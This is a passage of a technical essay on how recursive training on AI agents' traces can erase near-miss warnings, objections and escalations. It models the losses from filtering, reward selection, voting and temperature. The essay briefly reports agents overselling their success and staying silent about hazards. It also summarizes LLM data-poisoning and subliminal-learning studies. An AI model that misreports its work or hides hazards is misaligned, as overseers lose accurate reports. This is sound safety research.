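Suresh and colleagues tested their result on n-gram models, which predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones. They trained the first model on Wikitext-2 and each later model on a million tokens generated by the one before it. Their proof covers only a model that ignores context, but the bounds stayed close to the number of distinct tokens that survived even when the models used longer contexts. They conjecture that if large language models come closer to this kind of fitting, they may take a very large number of rounds to forget relatively frequent words and phrases. They call their distributions almost toy-like and leave training on mixtures of human and model data to future work.

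N-gram models, like the models in the proof, work by counting, but neural networks don't simply count. Gilestro measured how far small trained networks depart from drift. Networks that generate sequences, which are more similar to language models, spread some probability onto items they had never seen. They collapsed more slowly than drift predicts but kept producing spurious items. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and redraw images, concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster than drift predicts. He trained one on handwritten digits of thirty kinds (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), then trained each new copy only on the previous copy's drawings. After fifteen generations, it drew a single blurred shape.

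The first kind of error weakens the claim that a lost type can never return. A language model that read accident reports during its original training may well describe a near miss even if no trace in its latest training set contains one. If developers restart each generation from a model trained on human text, as *EE-MCP* does, much of that ability should come back every time. If model outputs replace all the training data, whether the ability returns would depend on how much the network smooths. Smoothing also makes loss harder to measure because, as Gilestro notes, a network can retain every type and still produce them in the wrong proportions.

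How developers generate traces matters because the method can add a bias against rare text to the effect of chance, as beam search did in the OPT-125m experiment. Chance alone leaves the average frequency of a rare type unchanged, but a bias lowers it in every round, so 20 copies protect much less against bias than against chance.

The number of examples in a class can also hold steady while their content changes. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained image generators on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes and accessories. Each training set mixed fresh real pictures with the previous generator's output, some of it randomly perturbed. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen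 to 57% of their original share. The perturbations had pushed other items into the bag category and pushed real bags away from their typical form. If near-miss reports changed in the same way, an automatic count might stay level because remarks about minor glitches had replaced accounts of real hazards.

Zhang and colleagues also replace the assumption of perfect fitting with measurement. They still calculate the effect of chance exactly, with separate counts for real, copied and perturbed examples. They then train the model for single generations from many starting counts, measure how its output differs from its training data, and combine these measurements with the chance calculation to forecast the risk of collapse over six generations. They tested this on ten types of generator trained on simple two-dimensional data. For nine of them, the forecasts missed the true risk by an average of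 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. The error was 16.4 points for the tenth, a standard version of an image-generation method called DDIM, whose behavior kept changing from one generation to the next. Each training set had only 128 examples, and none of the generators wrote text.

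## How the choice of training traces removes warnings and objections

By chance alone, near-miss reports disappear no faster than other equally rare records. But developers seldom train on every trace. They shorten traces, drop repeats, discard failures and keep the outputs that score best, and any of these steps can disproportionately remove warnings. The steps also affect near-miss reports, objections and escalations differently.

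### Whether the agent writes the warning

A filter can keep only the warnings that agents write. The best figures on how often agents stop or ask in real use come from coding. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to public logging. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in reply to one message. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and after about 46% of prompts they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure.

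Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses the company's own usage data, reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Requests for approval or confirmation before an action, the closest of its reasons to an escalation, made up 11% of stops. If that share held in the SWE-chat sessions, Claude Code stopped for approval in about one turn in 300. This estimate is rough because Baumann and colleagues found a much smaller share of stops than Anthropic did.

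Neither study counts near-miss reports or objections. Baumann and colleagues labeled disagreement in users' messages but not in the agents' replies. They cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research organization, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the sessions. An agent that does this is unlikely to report a near miss, such as almost deleting a database.

### Summaries and near-duplicates

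Long traces can exceed what a model can take in at once, so developers shorten them. In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) train an agent to operate a desktop computer from screenshots. Each training example contains the screenshots, reasoning and actions from the five most recent steps, but only a text list of actions from earlier ones. If a developer treated the database trace this way, and the agent had found the live database ten steps before the end, the last example would contain the warning without the listing that justified it. The successor would learn to write such warnings without learning what evidence justifies them.

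A simple length limit can do more damage. *SWE-smith* (2025), a project that generates training tasks for coding agents, used a maximum of 32,768 tokens. A developer who cuts off longer traces at such a limit removes the final report first.

When a model writes the summary, what it keeps depends largely on its instructions. In *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou et al., 2026), a model summarizes each trace before another prompt scores it. The instructions ask for discovered problems and unresolved failures, and forbid presenting a failed phase as a success. Such a summary would probably mention the near miss if the model recognized it as a problem. An objection is more likely to be lost because, once overruled, it leads to no action, and a summary organized by actions and results has no obvious place for it. An escalation is easier to keep because it explains why the trace ends where it does.

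Developers may also remove near-duplicates, which are common when agents attempt the same task several times. A database trace with the two warning sentences differs from one without them by perhaps 30 words in several thousand, so a program that compares overlapping text would probably treat the two as copies. Keeping one copy at random doesn't favor the trace without the warning, but keeping the shortest removes the warning. Objections can be lost in the same way, because agents that accepted the plan leave traces containing nearly the same conversation. An escalated trace is easier to distinguish from finished runs because it ends early.

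Removing near-copies can also raise the share of warnings in the training data. If every routine trace has four near-copies and each warning is unlike any other trace, the program keeps a fifth of the routine traces and all the warnings, making warnings about five times as common. But if 20 reports described the same hazard in almost the same words, the program would keep only one.

### Filters for task success

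The best-documented way to choose training traces is to filter for success. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, a model attempts many tasks, a program checks the results, and the developer trains only on the runs that pass. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train agents, and *FailForge* (2026) reports that most training pipelines for coding agents discard failed runs.

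Selection can discard a large share of the traces. For *Marathoner*, Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model to work on programming tasks for ten hours or more. A larger model, Kimi K3, attempted 53,000 tasks with each of three harnesses. A run counted as a success only if the code passed every unit test, and the researchers kept 40,820 runs. Assuming one run per task and harness, they discarded about 74% of 159,000 runs.

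For *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers ran a model ten times on each task and kept the 6,548 runs that passed the tests. The model could solve only about 11% of a standard benchmark at that point, so if the training tasks were similarly hard, nearly nine in ten runs went unused. *SWE-World* (2026) describes filtering runs in two stages. The researchers first discard runs with invalid tool calls, timeouts, too much text, too many turns or no final submission, then keep only those that pass a surrogate evaluation used in place of real tests.

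A near-miss report usually passes filters like these because the task succeeded. The engineer got the disk space she needed, and unit tests don't check the final report.

Traces in which an agent stops to ask a person for guidance are almost never selected for training. If an agent stops to ask whether a database is live, it has made no final submission under the *SWE-World* rules, and its unfinished code fails the tests under the *Marathoner* rule. In ordinary use, the engineer could answer and the agent could go on to succeed, but an automated run may have nobody to answer.

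Success filters also bias which objections remain in the training data. Suppose agents object to 100 plans but carry them out anyway, and 30 fail for the reasons the agents gave. The filter discards those 30 traces and keeps the 70 in which the plan worked, so the training set contains only objections that look needless. A successor model could learn from these traces that an objection has no bearing on what happens next.

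Developers have good reasons to filter. According to *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, training on unresolved runs degrades performance because the model learns to imitate mistakes. The small model in *Marathoner* improved from 27.3% to 49.7% on Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, after training on the successful runs. Zhang and colleagues also see the filter as a check on the tasks, since a task that a strong model has solved probably has no defects. But a good agent should object or stop when a task has contradictory or dangerous instructions, so the filter removes some of these rare situations as well as the rare responses.

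Some methods recover part of what the filter discards. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports a manual review of 20 unresolved runs that classified at most 24% of the steps as mistakes. Its method therefore uses a second model to judge each step and mark which ones are worth training on. A correct objection to a plan that later failed could return to the training set this way if the judge recognized its value. *FailForge* lists other approaches, such as giving failed runs a different weight or combining them with successful ones, but warns that many are difficult to apply to large coding tasks, where it is hard to tell which step caused a failure.

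### Rewards for finishing and rewards for stopping

After filtering, many developers continue with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. In *Marathoner*, the model attempts each task eight times, and training favors the attempts that score better. If one attempt solves the task and another escalates, training makes escalation less likely. If all eight fail, there is nothing to learn from comparing them, and according to *FailForge*, some methods drop such groups of attempts. The tasks where every attempt fails include those an agent should hand back to a human.

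Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for exceptionally valuable work in the second half of a run. Their scoring prompt gives the example of finding and fixing a hidden bug. An agent that noticed the live database on the deletion list might earn the bonus, but it would earn the same amount whether or not it told the engineer.

*EvoCUA* shows that a training recipe can preserve examples of an agent stopping. When a task is infeasible, Xue and colleagues delete the agent's intermediate actions and keep only its reasoning and its final action, which declares failure. They also train the model on pairs of responses to a mistake, teaching it to prefer stopping, noting the unexpected screen and planning a repair to carrying on blindly. However, the recipe also hides steps that a judging model considers redundant. These could easily include precautionary checks that found nothing, and an agent that no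 longer makes such checks will find fewer near misses to report.

Anthropic states that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. A developer who rewards stopping has to distinguish justified stops from premature ones, because a filter that kept every escalation would also keep those where the agent gave up too early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which tests coding agents with and without an escalation tool, defines two errors. An agent persists too long if it already has enough evidence that a lasting barrier blocks the task but keeps making fruitless calls, uses up its steps or resorts to unsafe requests. It hands off too early if it stops before it has that evidence, or gives up on a fault it could have worked around.

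### Majority agreement

When a task has no automatic test, a developer can ask several agents for an answer and keep only the answers that agree with the majority. If the agents are judging whether a plan is sound, this always removes a lone objection. Escalations are usually removed too, because they give no answer to count. A near-miss report can survive if the vote covers only the result, since the agent that wrote it may have reached the same result as the others.

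The vote can also be on whether to give a warning. Suppose five agents independently decide whether to report the same near miss, and the developer keeps only the traces on the majority side. In the world where agents reported 20 of 2,000 near misses, each agent has a 1% chance of reporting. A report survives only if at least two of the other four agents also report, which happens about 0.06% of the time. The chance that any of the 20 reports survives is about 1%.

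The same rule has the opposite effect in the world where agents reported 20 of 25 near misses. Each agent has an 80% chance of reporting, so a trace with a report has a 97% chance of surviving, compared with 18% for a silent trace. Majority agreement strengthens whatever most agents already do. A developer could use it to make reporting more consistent where it is already common, but it would almost certainly eliminate reporting where it is rare.

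### The retention factor

The effects of all these steps can be combined in a single number. The retention factor, written $s$ from here on, is the rate at which warnings pass the selection of training data, divided by the rate for ordinary traces:

$$s = \frac{\text{share of warnings kept}}{\text{share of ordinary traces kept}}$$

A filter that keeps 26% of ordinary traces and 13% of those with near-miss reports has $s = 0.5$. This can happen even if the filter ignores the reports, because near misses may be more common on difficult tasks, which agents fail more often. A strict filter can still have $s = 1$. If it discards 74% of both groups, the share of warnings stays the same, although the smaller training set makes chance losses more likely. When traces pass through several steps, the ratios multiply, so five steps with a ratio of 0.9 each give an overall $s$ of 0.59.

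Suppose that warnings make up a share $p$ of the traces a model writes. After selection, their share is

$$p' = \frac{sp}{1-p+sp} \approx sp \quad \text{when } p \text{ is small}$$

Under replacement, with a training set of constant size, each ordinary trace leaves an average of one copy in the next set, and each warning leaves an average of $s$ copies. The only change to the family-line calculation for chance alone is therefore to multiply the average number of children by $s$. Starting from $L$ warnings, the expected number after $k$ generations is $Ls^k$. With 20 warnings and $s = 0.5$, the expected number is 10 after one generation, 5 after two and about 0.6 after five.

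The chance of survival follows from the same change, because the number of children whose own lines last now averages $s$ times its former value:

$$g_1 = 1, \qquad g_{k+1} = 1-e^{-s g_k}, \qquad P(\text{survives } k \text{ generations}) \approx 1-e^{-Ls g_k}$$

For $s = 0.5$, $g_1$ to $g_5$ are 1, 0.39, 0.18, 0.085 and 0.042. With 20 reports, the exponent for five generations is $20 \times 0.5 \times 0.042 = 0.42$, which gives a 34% chance that at least one report remains. With $s = 1$, the chance is 99.8%. The table shows how the result depends on $s$ for 20 reports in a large training set.

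| Retention factor | Expected reports after 5 generations | Chance that any survive 5 | Expected reports after 10 generations | Chance that any survive 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 99.8% | 20 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 11.8 | 99% | 7.0 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 94% | 2.1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 34% | 0.02 | 1% |

Starting with more reports protects much less against selection than against chance. When $s = 1$, doubling the number of reports roughly doubles how long they last. When $s = 0.5$, 40 reports shrink to about 20 in one generation, so doubling the number makes them last only one more generation.

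Selection also makes sudden losses plausible. Chance alone almost never removes all 20 reports within three generations, but with $s = 0.5$ they all disappear that quickly in about 17% of runs. When $s = 0$, as it is for escalations under a strict success filter, none reach the next training set, no matter how many the agents wrote.

The table treats warnings as a small share of all traces and ignores the new near misses that keep arising in users' tasks. These matter when most agents report them. Selection with $s = 0.5$ halves the odds of reporting in each generation. If agents start by reporting 20 of 25 near misses, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:8 after five generations, and the successor reports about three of 25. This is a steep decline, but it leaves more than the 0.6 reports expected when agents start at 20 of 2,000.

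### What repeated selection by preference does

Reviewers often choose between whole outputs instead of applying a test. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when a model retrains repeatedly on such choices. Their example was image services such as Midjourney, which offers four images per prompt and lets the user pick one.

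In their model, the generator draws $K$ outputs independently, and a person picks one with a probability proportional to its weight $w(x) = e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is a reward that measures how much people like output $x$. The next model trains only on the chosen outputs. If $p_t(x)$ is the share of output $x$ in generation $t$, then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H(x), \qquad H(x) = K \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x)+w(x_1)+\dots+w(x_{K-1})}\right]$$

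Here $x_1, \dots, x_{K-1}$ are the outputs competing with $x$. The multiplier $H$ lies between 0 and $K$. When warnings are rare, $H$ for a warning is approximately the retention factor. Suppose a coding tool offers the engineer four versions of a final report, and reviewers prefer a report without a warning in 70% of pairs. Then $H$ for the warning is 0.5, the same as in the worked example, even though reviewers don't strongly dislike warnings.

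Ferbach and colleagues prove that average reward rises in every generation, by an amount that depends on how much rewards vary:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\left[e^{r}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_t\left[e^{r}\right] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward the first model can reach. The average reward cannot exceed $r_*$, so its gains must eventually shrink to zero, and therefore so must the variance of the reward. In the end, the model produces only outputs with the highest reward.

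Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, though. Near-miss reports would keep their share if reviewers gave every finished task the same score, with or without a warning. Any penalty for warnings, however small, would eventually remove these reports if some reports without warnings earn the top score. With a large $K$, a 52.5% preference for reports without warnings gives $s \approx 0.9$, which halves the share of warnings about every seven generations.

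With a large $K$, repeated selection also resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to increase its reward while penalizing departures from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues show that $t$ rounds of curation amount to RLHF with a penalty of strength $1/t$, so the penalty weakens with every generation. A developer could therefore apply strong preference training without intending to.

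The proof makes the strong assumption that each new model reproduces the distribution of chosen outputs exactly, which implies unlimited data and removes the effect of chance. It also assumes that the reward has an upper limit, that the first model already produces outputs with rewards arbitrarily close to that limit, and that people's preferences never change. Real training sets are finite, so rare warnings would disappear sooner than in the proof, where their share only approaches zero.

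Ferbach and colleagues also tested the process on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 pictures and the researchers kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that a picture showed a plane, the output collapsed to planes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A reward for clear, confident final reports could remove warnings in the same way, even if nobody meant to penalize them.

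Later work no longer assumes that preferences are fixed and honest. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) treats preferences as changing along with the model and identifies preference drift and loss of diversity as risks. An engineer who rarely sees near-miss reports might come to regard one as a sign of poor work, which would lower $s$ further. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers people who deliberately manipulate the choices and finds that a limited amount of real data is not enough to stop them. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that selection against an incomplete reference can erase the tail even when developers keep earlier data.

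### When selection favors warnings

By the same calculation, selection can also make warnings more common. If reviewers prefer a final report that admits a near miss to one that omits it in 70% of pairs, and again choose among four, then $s = 1.75$ and 20 reports become about 330 after five generations. Even a single report has about a 71% chance of founding a line that never dies out, whereas every line eventually dies out when $s$ is at or below 1. A filter that keeps correct escalations on infeasible tasks, like the one in *EvoCUA*, could raise $s$ for escalations if it kept a larger share of them than of ordinary traces.

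The number of near misses limits the number of true reports. In the world with 2,000 near misses, growth at $s = 1.75$ would produce about 3,000 reports by the ninth generation. If reviewers compare each report with the tool results, they can reject the false ones, and the number levels off near 2,000. If they read only the final reports, false alarms multiply as fast as true reports, and an agent that never came near the live database gets the same credit as the one that removed it from the list.

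## What a model learns from a few warnings and what it writes afterwards

The calculations for chance and selection assumed that a successor writes warnings exactly as often as they appear in its training data. Real models do not, because they often fail to learn what appears only a few times in training, and because text generation settings change how often they write what they have learned.

### Learning from a few examples

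In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) linked language models' poor answers about obscure facts to how rarely those facts occur in training data. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and over 55% when there were 10,000. Even ten overstates the number of useful documents, because only a third of those they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

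To test whether frequency was the cause, they trained a smaller model twice, once on a full dataset and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the full dataset. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the model had answered those badly even with the documents. People given the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions weren't simply harder.

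Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article, and as recalled if the model could also answer ordinary questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited pages. Reasoning first added 20 points for the least-visited pages and 11 for the most-visited.

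A model could likewise store a warning but fail to recall it. If a developer gave a successor the engineer's trace up to the final report, the successor might complete the report with the warning about the misleading name, but generate no warning about a similar name on another server. A model is probably less likely to store or recall a warning than one of these facts, because even an obscure Wikipedia fact is likely to occur in more training documents than a remark in a single trace.

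Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, invented biographies, inserted each one into educational web text a set number of times, from 1 to 256, and trained small models from scratch. The models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose as exposures increased from about 10 to 100. Twenty reports about the same hazard would fall within that range, but a single report would be well below it.

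Lower-precision arithmetic makes this worse. When Lu and Zhang did the models' main calculations with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the models needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, so 20 reports would have the effect of about 13. The average error on ordinary web text rose by only 2%.

If a successor learns almost nothing from fewer than about ten examples, warnings disappear sooner than the family-line calculation predicts. With a retention factor of 0.5, the number of reports about the same hazard falls from 20 to about five after two generations. Under that calculation the warning has survived, but a model trained on only five examples may not write any such reports.

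The threshold isn't fixed, however. When Lu and Zhang trained models on biographies alone, the steep part of the learning curve moved down to two to four exposures by the end of training, although the setup differed in other ways. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of models and data for tracing knowledge through training, includes a model that learned some facts it had seen only one to ten times in a stretch of training and forgot some it had seen more than a thousand times. It learned the most facts in the last stretch. In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), language models handled rare words much worse than common ones but did better than chance on words they had seen once, perhaps because they knew the words' parts. A warning about a misleading database name also has familiar parts, which may make it easier to learn than an invented person's birthday.

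### A fixed number or a fixed share

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to make a model misbehave when it meets a particular cue, suggests that a model may still learn from a few warnings as ordinary traces reduce their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments in which a roughly constant number of documents, a few hundred, was enough for models of very different sizes, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. Further training on clean data weakened the effect somewhat. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic, which took part in the work, describes the behaviors as simple and low-stakes.

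Experiments on rare facts are a better guide to 20 near-miss reports than poisoning experiments are. Twenty reports are far fewer than a few hundred planted documents, and they are less alike, since planted documents all pair the same cue with the same kind of response. If the 20 reports concern 20 different hazards, they have little in common except that the agent mentioned a problem, and the cue for mentioning it is buried in a different tool result each time. The training data may also contain far more traces in which agents stayed silent after the same cue, as when agents report only 20 of 2,000 near misses. A poisoned dataset normally contains no such counterexamples, because the cue appears only in the planted documents.

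The poisoning result may still hold when warnings are diluted. If it does, adding 100,000 traces without near misses would do little to weaken what a model learns from the 20 reports, provided all 20 stay in the training set. The number of reports would also matter more than their percentage, which is one reason to consider repeating them.

### How temperature changes what a model writes

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and then draws one at random. Developers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model uses its probabilities as they are. Below 1, likely tokens become more likely and unlikely ones less so, which makes the output more predictable. If $\theta_i$ is the model's original probability for option $i$, the probability at temperature $T$ is

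$$\theta_i(T) = \frac{\theta_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j \theta_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose an agent that doubts a plan has only two options, to object or to go along, and that it objects with probability $p_0$. Temperature then multiplies the log-odds of an objection by $1/T$. If each successor trains only on its predecessor's output and learns the new probabilities exactly, the multiplication repeats in every generation:

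$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \frac{1}{T^k}\,\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

At $T = 0.7$, an objection that agents make in 20% of cases starts with odds of 1 to 4. The odds fall to about 1 to 7 after one generation, 1 to 17 after two and 1 to 57 after three. The table shows the percentages for several starting points.

| Cases with a warning at the start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
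| 1% | 0.14% | 0.008% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 12% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | 98.9% | 99.8% |

A warning spreads if agents start out giving it in more than half of the cases where it applies, and fades if they give it in fewer than half. The formula does not include how often the situation arises, so a warning that agents give in 90% of cases becomes more reliable even if the hazard turns up once in 10,000 tasks. Contested objections that only a minority of agents would make fade even if doubtful plans come up every day. If agents reported 20 of 2,000 near misses, they would report about three of 2,000 after one generation.

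Sampling at temperature $T$ has the same effect on the odds of a warning as a filter with a retention factor of $s = (\text{odds})^{1/T-1}$. At $T = 0.7$, $s$ is 0.55 for a warning that agents give in 20% of cases and 0.14 for one they give in 1%. Low temperature therefore removes a larger fraction of warnings as they become rarer, whereas a filter with a constant $s$ removes the same fraction of rare warnings in each generation.

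This toy calculation ignores the fact that models write one token at a time. Suppose agents object in 60% of cases but have six equally common ways to begin an objection, while those who go along always begin with the same word. Each objection opening has a probability of 10%, compared with 40% for the single word. At $T = 0.7$, the share of objections drops from 60% to 45%, even though objecting was the majority response. Low temperature can also make a warning more common. If an agent gives a warning only after three successive choices, each with a probability of 58.5%, the warning appears in 20% of cases. At $T = 0.7$, the probability of each choice rises to 62% and that of the warning to 24%. Whether a real warning fades therefore depends partly on how the model words it.

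*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, by Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), gives a general result for a model that trains on outside data, then repeatedly generates an output, adds it to the data and retrains on all of it. They prove that at any temperature below 1, the model ends up producing only a few outputs, and in the ideal case almost always just one. At any temperature above 1, some outputs may keep a probability near zero while the rest become equally common. At exactly 1, the probabilities drift at random. The drift stays limited if training errors average out, and it is smaller when the original dataset is larger.

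The proof assumes that the model can match its data closely. The collapse still happens if a limited amount of new outside data is added in each round, but a large enough amount can prevent it. The proof covers only the long run, but the update rule gives a rough idea of the speed. For the two-way choice at $T = 0.7$, objections that start at 20% of the data fall to about 15% once the dataset has doubled, 10% once it has quadrupled and 7% once it has grown eightfold. If each generation's output completely replaced the previous data, objections would fall to 1.7% after three generations.

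Raising the temperature would bring objections back whether or not the plans deserve them. At $T = 1.25$, an objection rate of 20% rises to 33% over three generations of replacement, and a warning that agents give in 90% of cases becomes less common.

### What training on outputs leaves behind

A successor trained on its predecessor's outputs can learn only from what the predecessor writes. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of model-written text in a single round of training. Models trained only on web pages that another model had reworded did about as well as those trained on the original kind of page. Models trained only on "textbooks" that a model had written from keywords and outlines were notably worse at predicting real text. Words that were common in the test texts but rare or missing in the training data also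 raised the error. An agent's trace partly resembles both kinds of text, because the tool results come from a real server and the agent writes the final report.

A new model trained on an older model's outputs may not inherit abilities that the older model has but does not show. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean and then trained it to stop using Korean. This hid the ability without removing it, and a little further training on Korean brought it back. They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to match the suppressed model's outputs, and it learned English but not Korean. When later trained on Korean, the new model learned it much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean.

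The starting weights made the difference. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to match the outputs of a model trained only on English. The two models then behaved almost identically, but the bilingual model still recovered its Korean quickly.

An agent may likewise be able to recognize an unsafe plan and still go along with it. A successor trained from scratch on its traces would learn to go along, and would learn to recognize unsafe plans only if other training data taught it to. A successor made by training the old model further would probably keep the ability, so a few examples of objections might bring it out. Many successors fall between these two cases because developers restart from a base model pretrained on human text. Lee and colleagues also suppressed Korean deliberately and almost completely, whereas an agent that objects to 1% of unsafe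 plans still gives its successor some objections to learn from.

Other experiments have found that models can pass on a trait through training data that doesn't display it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure and repeat much of it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A researcher instructs a "teacher" model to love cats and has it continue sequences of random numbers. The researcher discards any output that contains anything but numbers and trains a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to name cats as its favorite animal.

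The subliminal learning and Korean results don't necessarily conflict, because their teachers differed. The subliminal learning teacher was instructed to love cats while it wrote numbers, and the instructions could slightly change which numbers it chose. Korean had little effect on the suppressed model's outputs.

If a tendency to warn can spread through unrelated data, a successor model might pick it up from traces that contain no warnings. A tendency to stay silent might spread in the same way, and a developer could not detect either by counting warnings in the training set. However, Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, a method called LoRA, and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. In one test, a student that had learned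 from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with the same instructions as in training, and in 13% with no instructions. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%.

Researchers still disagree about how fragile this transfer is. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer even when teacher and student did not share starting weights, training text, size or architecture, and in one small model even when the researchers retrained all the weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a single harmless trait down a chain of students, each trained from the same base model. The trait decayed slowly, and a student could have it without showing it when the test context differed from the training context. All of this work concerns simple preferences. Reporting a near miss is more complicated because an agent must first notice that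 something nearly went wrong.

### What fills the gap

A successor that learns little from the few warnings in its data responds to a near miss much as it would have without them. Griffiths and Kalish studied the extreme case in 2007, using a chain of idealized learners that each learn from data the previous one produced. Every learner starts with the same prior, meaning its beliefs before it sees any data. It updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, draws a hypothesis from them and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Over many rounds, the probability that a learner adopts a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed. Learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis instead can produce a different result, though the prior still influences it.

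In the earlier model of pure chance, a warning that reached zero never came back. A prior changes this. Suppose that a base model would report a share $m$ of near misses without any further training, that this tendency counts for as much as $c$ examples, and that each training set contains $n$ near misses. If the previous model reported a share $p$ of them, the successor reports on average

$$p' = \frac{np + cm}{n+c}$$

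Suppose that $m = 60\%$ and $c = 5$, both invented values, and that selection has reduced reporting to 12% before the developer stops filtering out reports. If each training set contains 25 near misses, reporting recovers to 20% after one generation, 41% after five and 52% after ten. If each set contains 2,000 near misses and reporting starts at 1%, it reaches only 2.5% after ten generations, because 2,000 examples outweigh a prior worth five examples. A helpful prior therefore helps most when the situation itself is rare, since there are too few examples to override it, and helps little when the situation is common but reports of it are rare.

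The prior can also limit the damage if selection continues. If selection halves the odds of reporting in every generation and each training set contains 25 near misses, reporting settles at about 18% instead of falling towards zero. With 2,000 near misses per training set, it settles at about 0.3%.

These figures depend on the base model tending to warn, which a developer would have to measure. A base model that can write a good accident report could still favor silence if it was trained on many more accounts of people finishing jobs without comment. Retraining would then gradually remove any reporting habit the developer had added, much as the harmless trait slowly decayed. The calculation also assumes the same prior in every generation. That roughly fits a developer who starts every generation from the same base model, but not one who keeps training the latest model or builds new base models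 from text that earlier models wrote.

At best, the prior restores the general habit of reporting near misses, without the engineer's particular warning about the misleading name.

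## Whether keeping the old records in the training set prevents the loss

Most of the losses calculated so far assume replacement, where the engineer's trace has only one chance to be copied before it is discarded. Under accumulation, a developer keeps every earlier trace and adds the new ones, so the warning about the misleading name stays in the pool through every later generation. Researchers who think the alarm over model collapse is exaggerated base much of their argument on this difference.

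### Bounded error when the old data stay

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with accumulating it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original. They then trained the next model from random weights, either on that dataset alone (replacement) or on the original and all the generated datasets so far (accumulation). Under replacement, the error on held-out stories rose with every generation, and faster when the models sampled at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. Under accumulation, it stayed level or fell for every model size and both temperatures.

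Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the result. In a control experiment, the training set grew at the same pace but contained only the latest model's stories. The error still rose, though more slowly.

They explained the difference with linear regression, which fits a simple rule to noisy examples. Every generation has the same real inputs, but from the second generation on, the previous model supplies the answers, and each round adds new noise. If $E_1$ is the average error of the first model, the $n$-th model has

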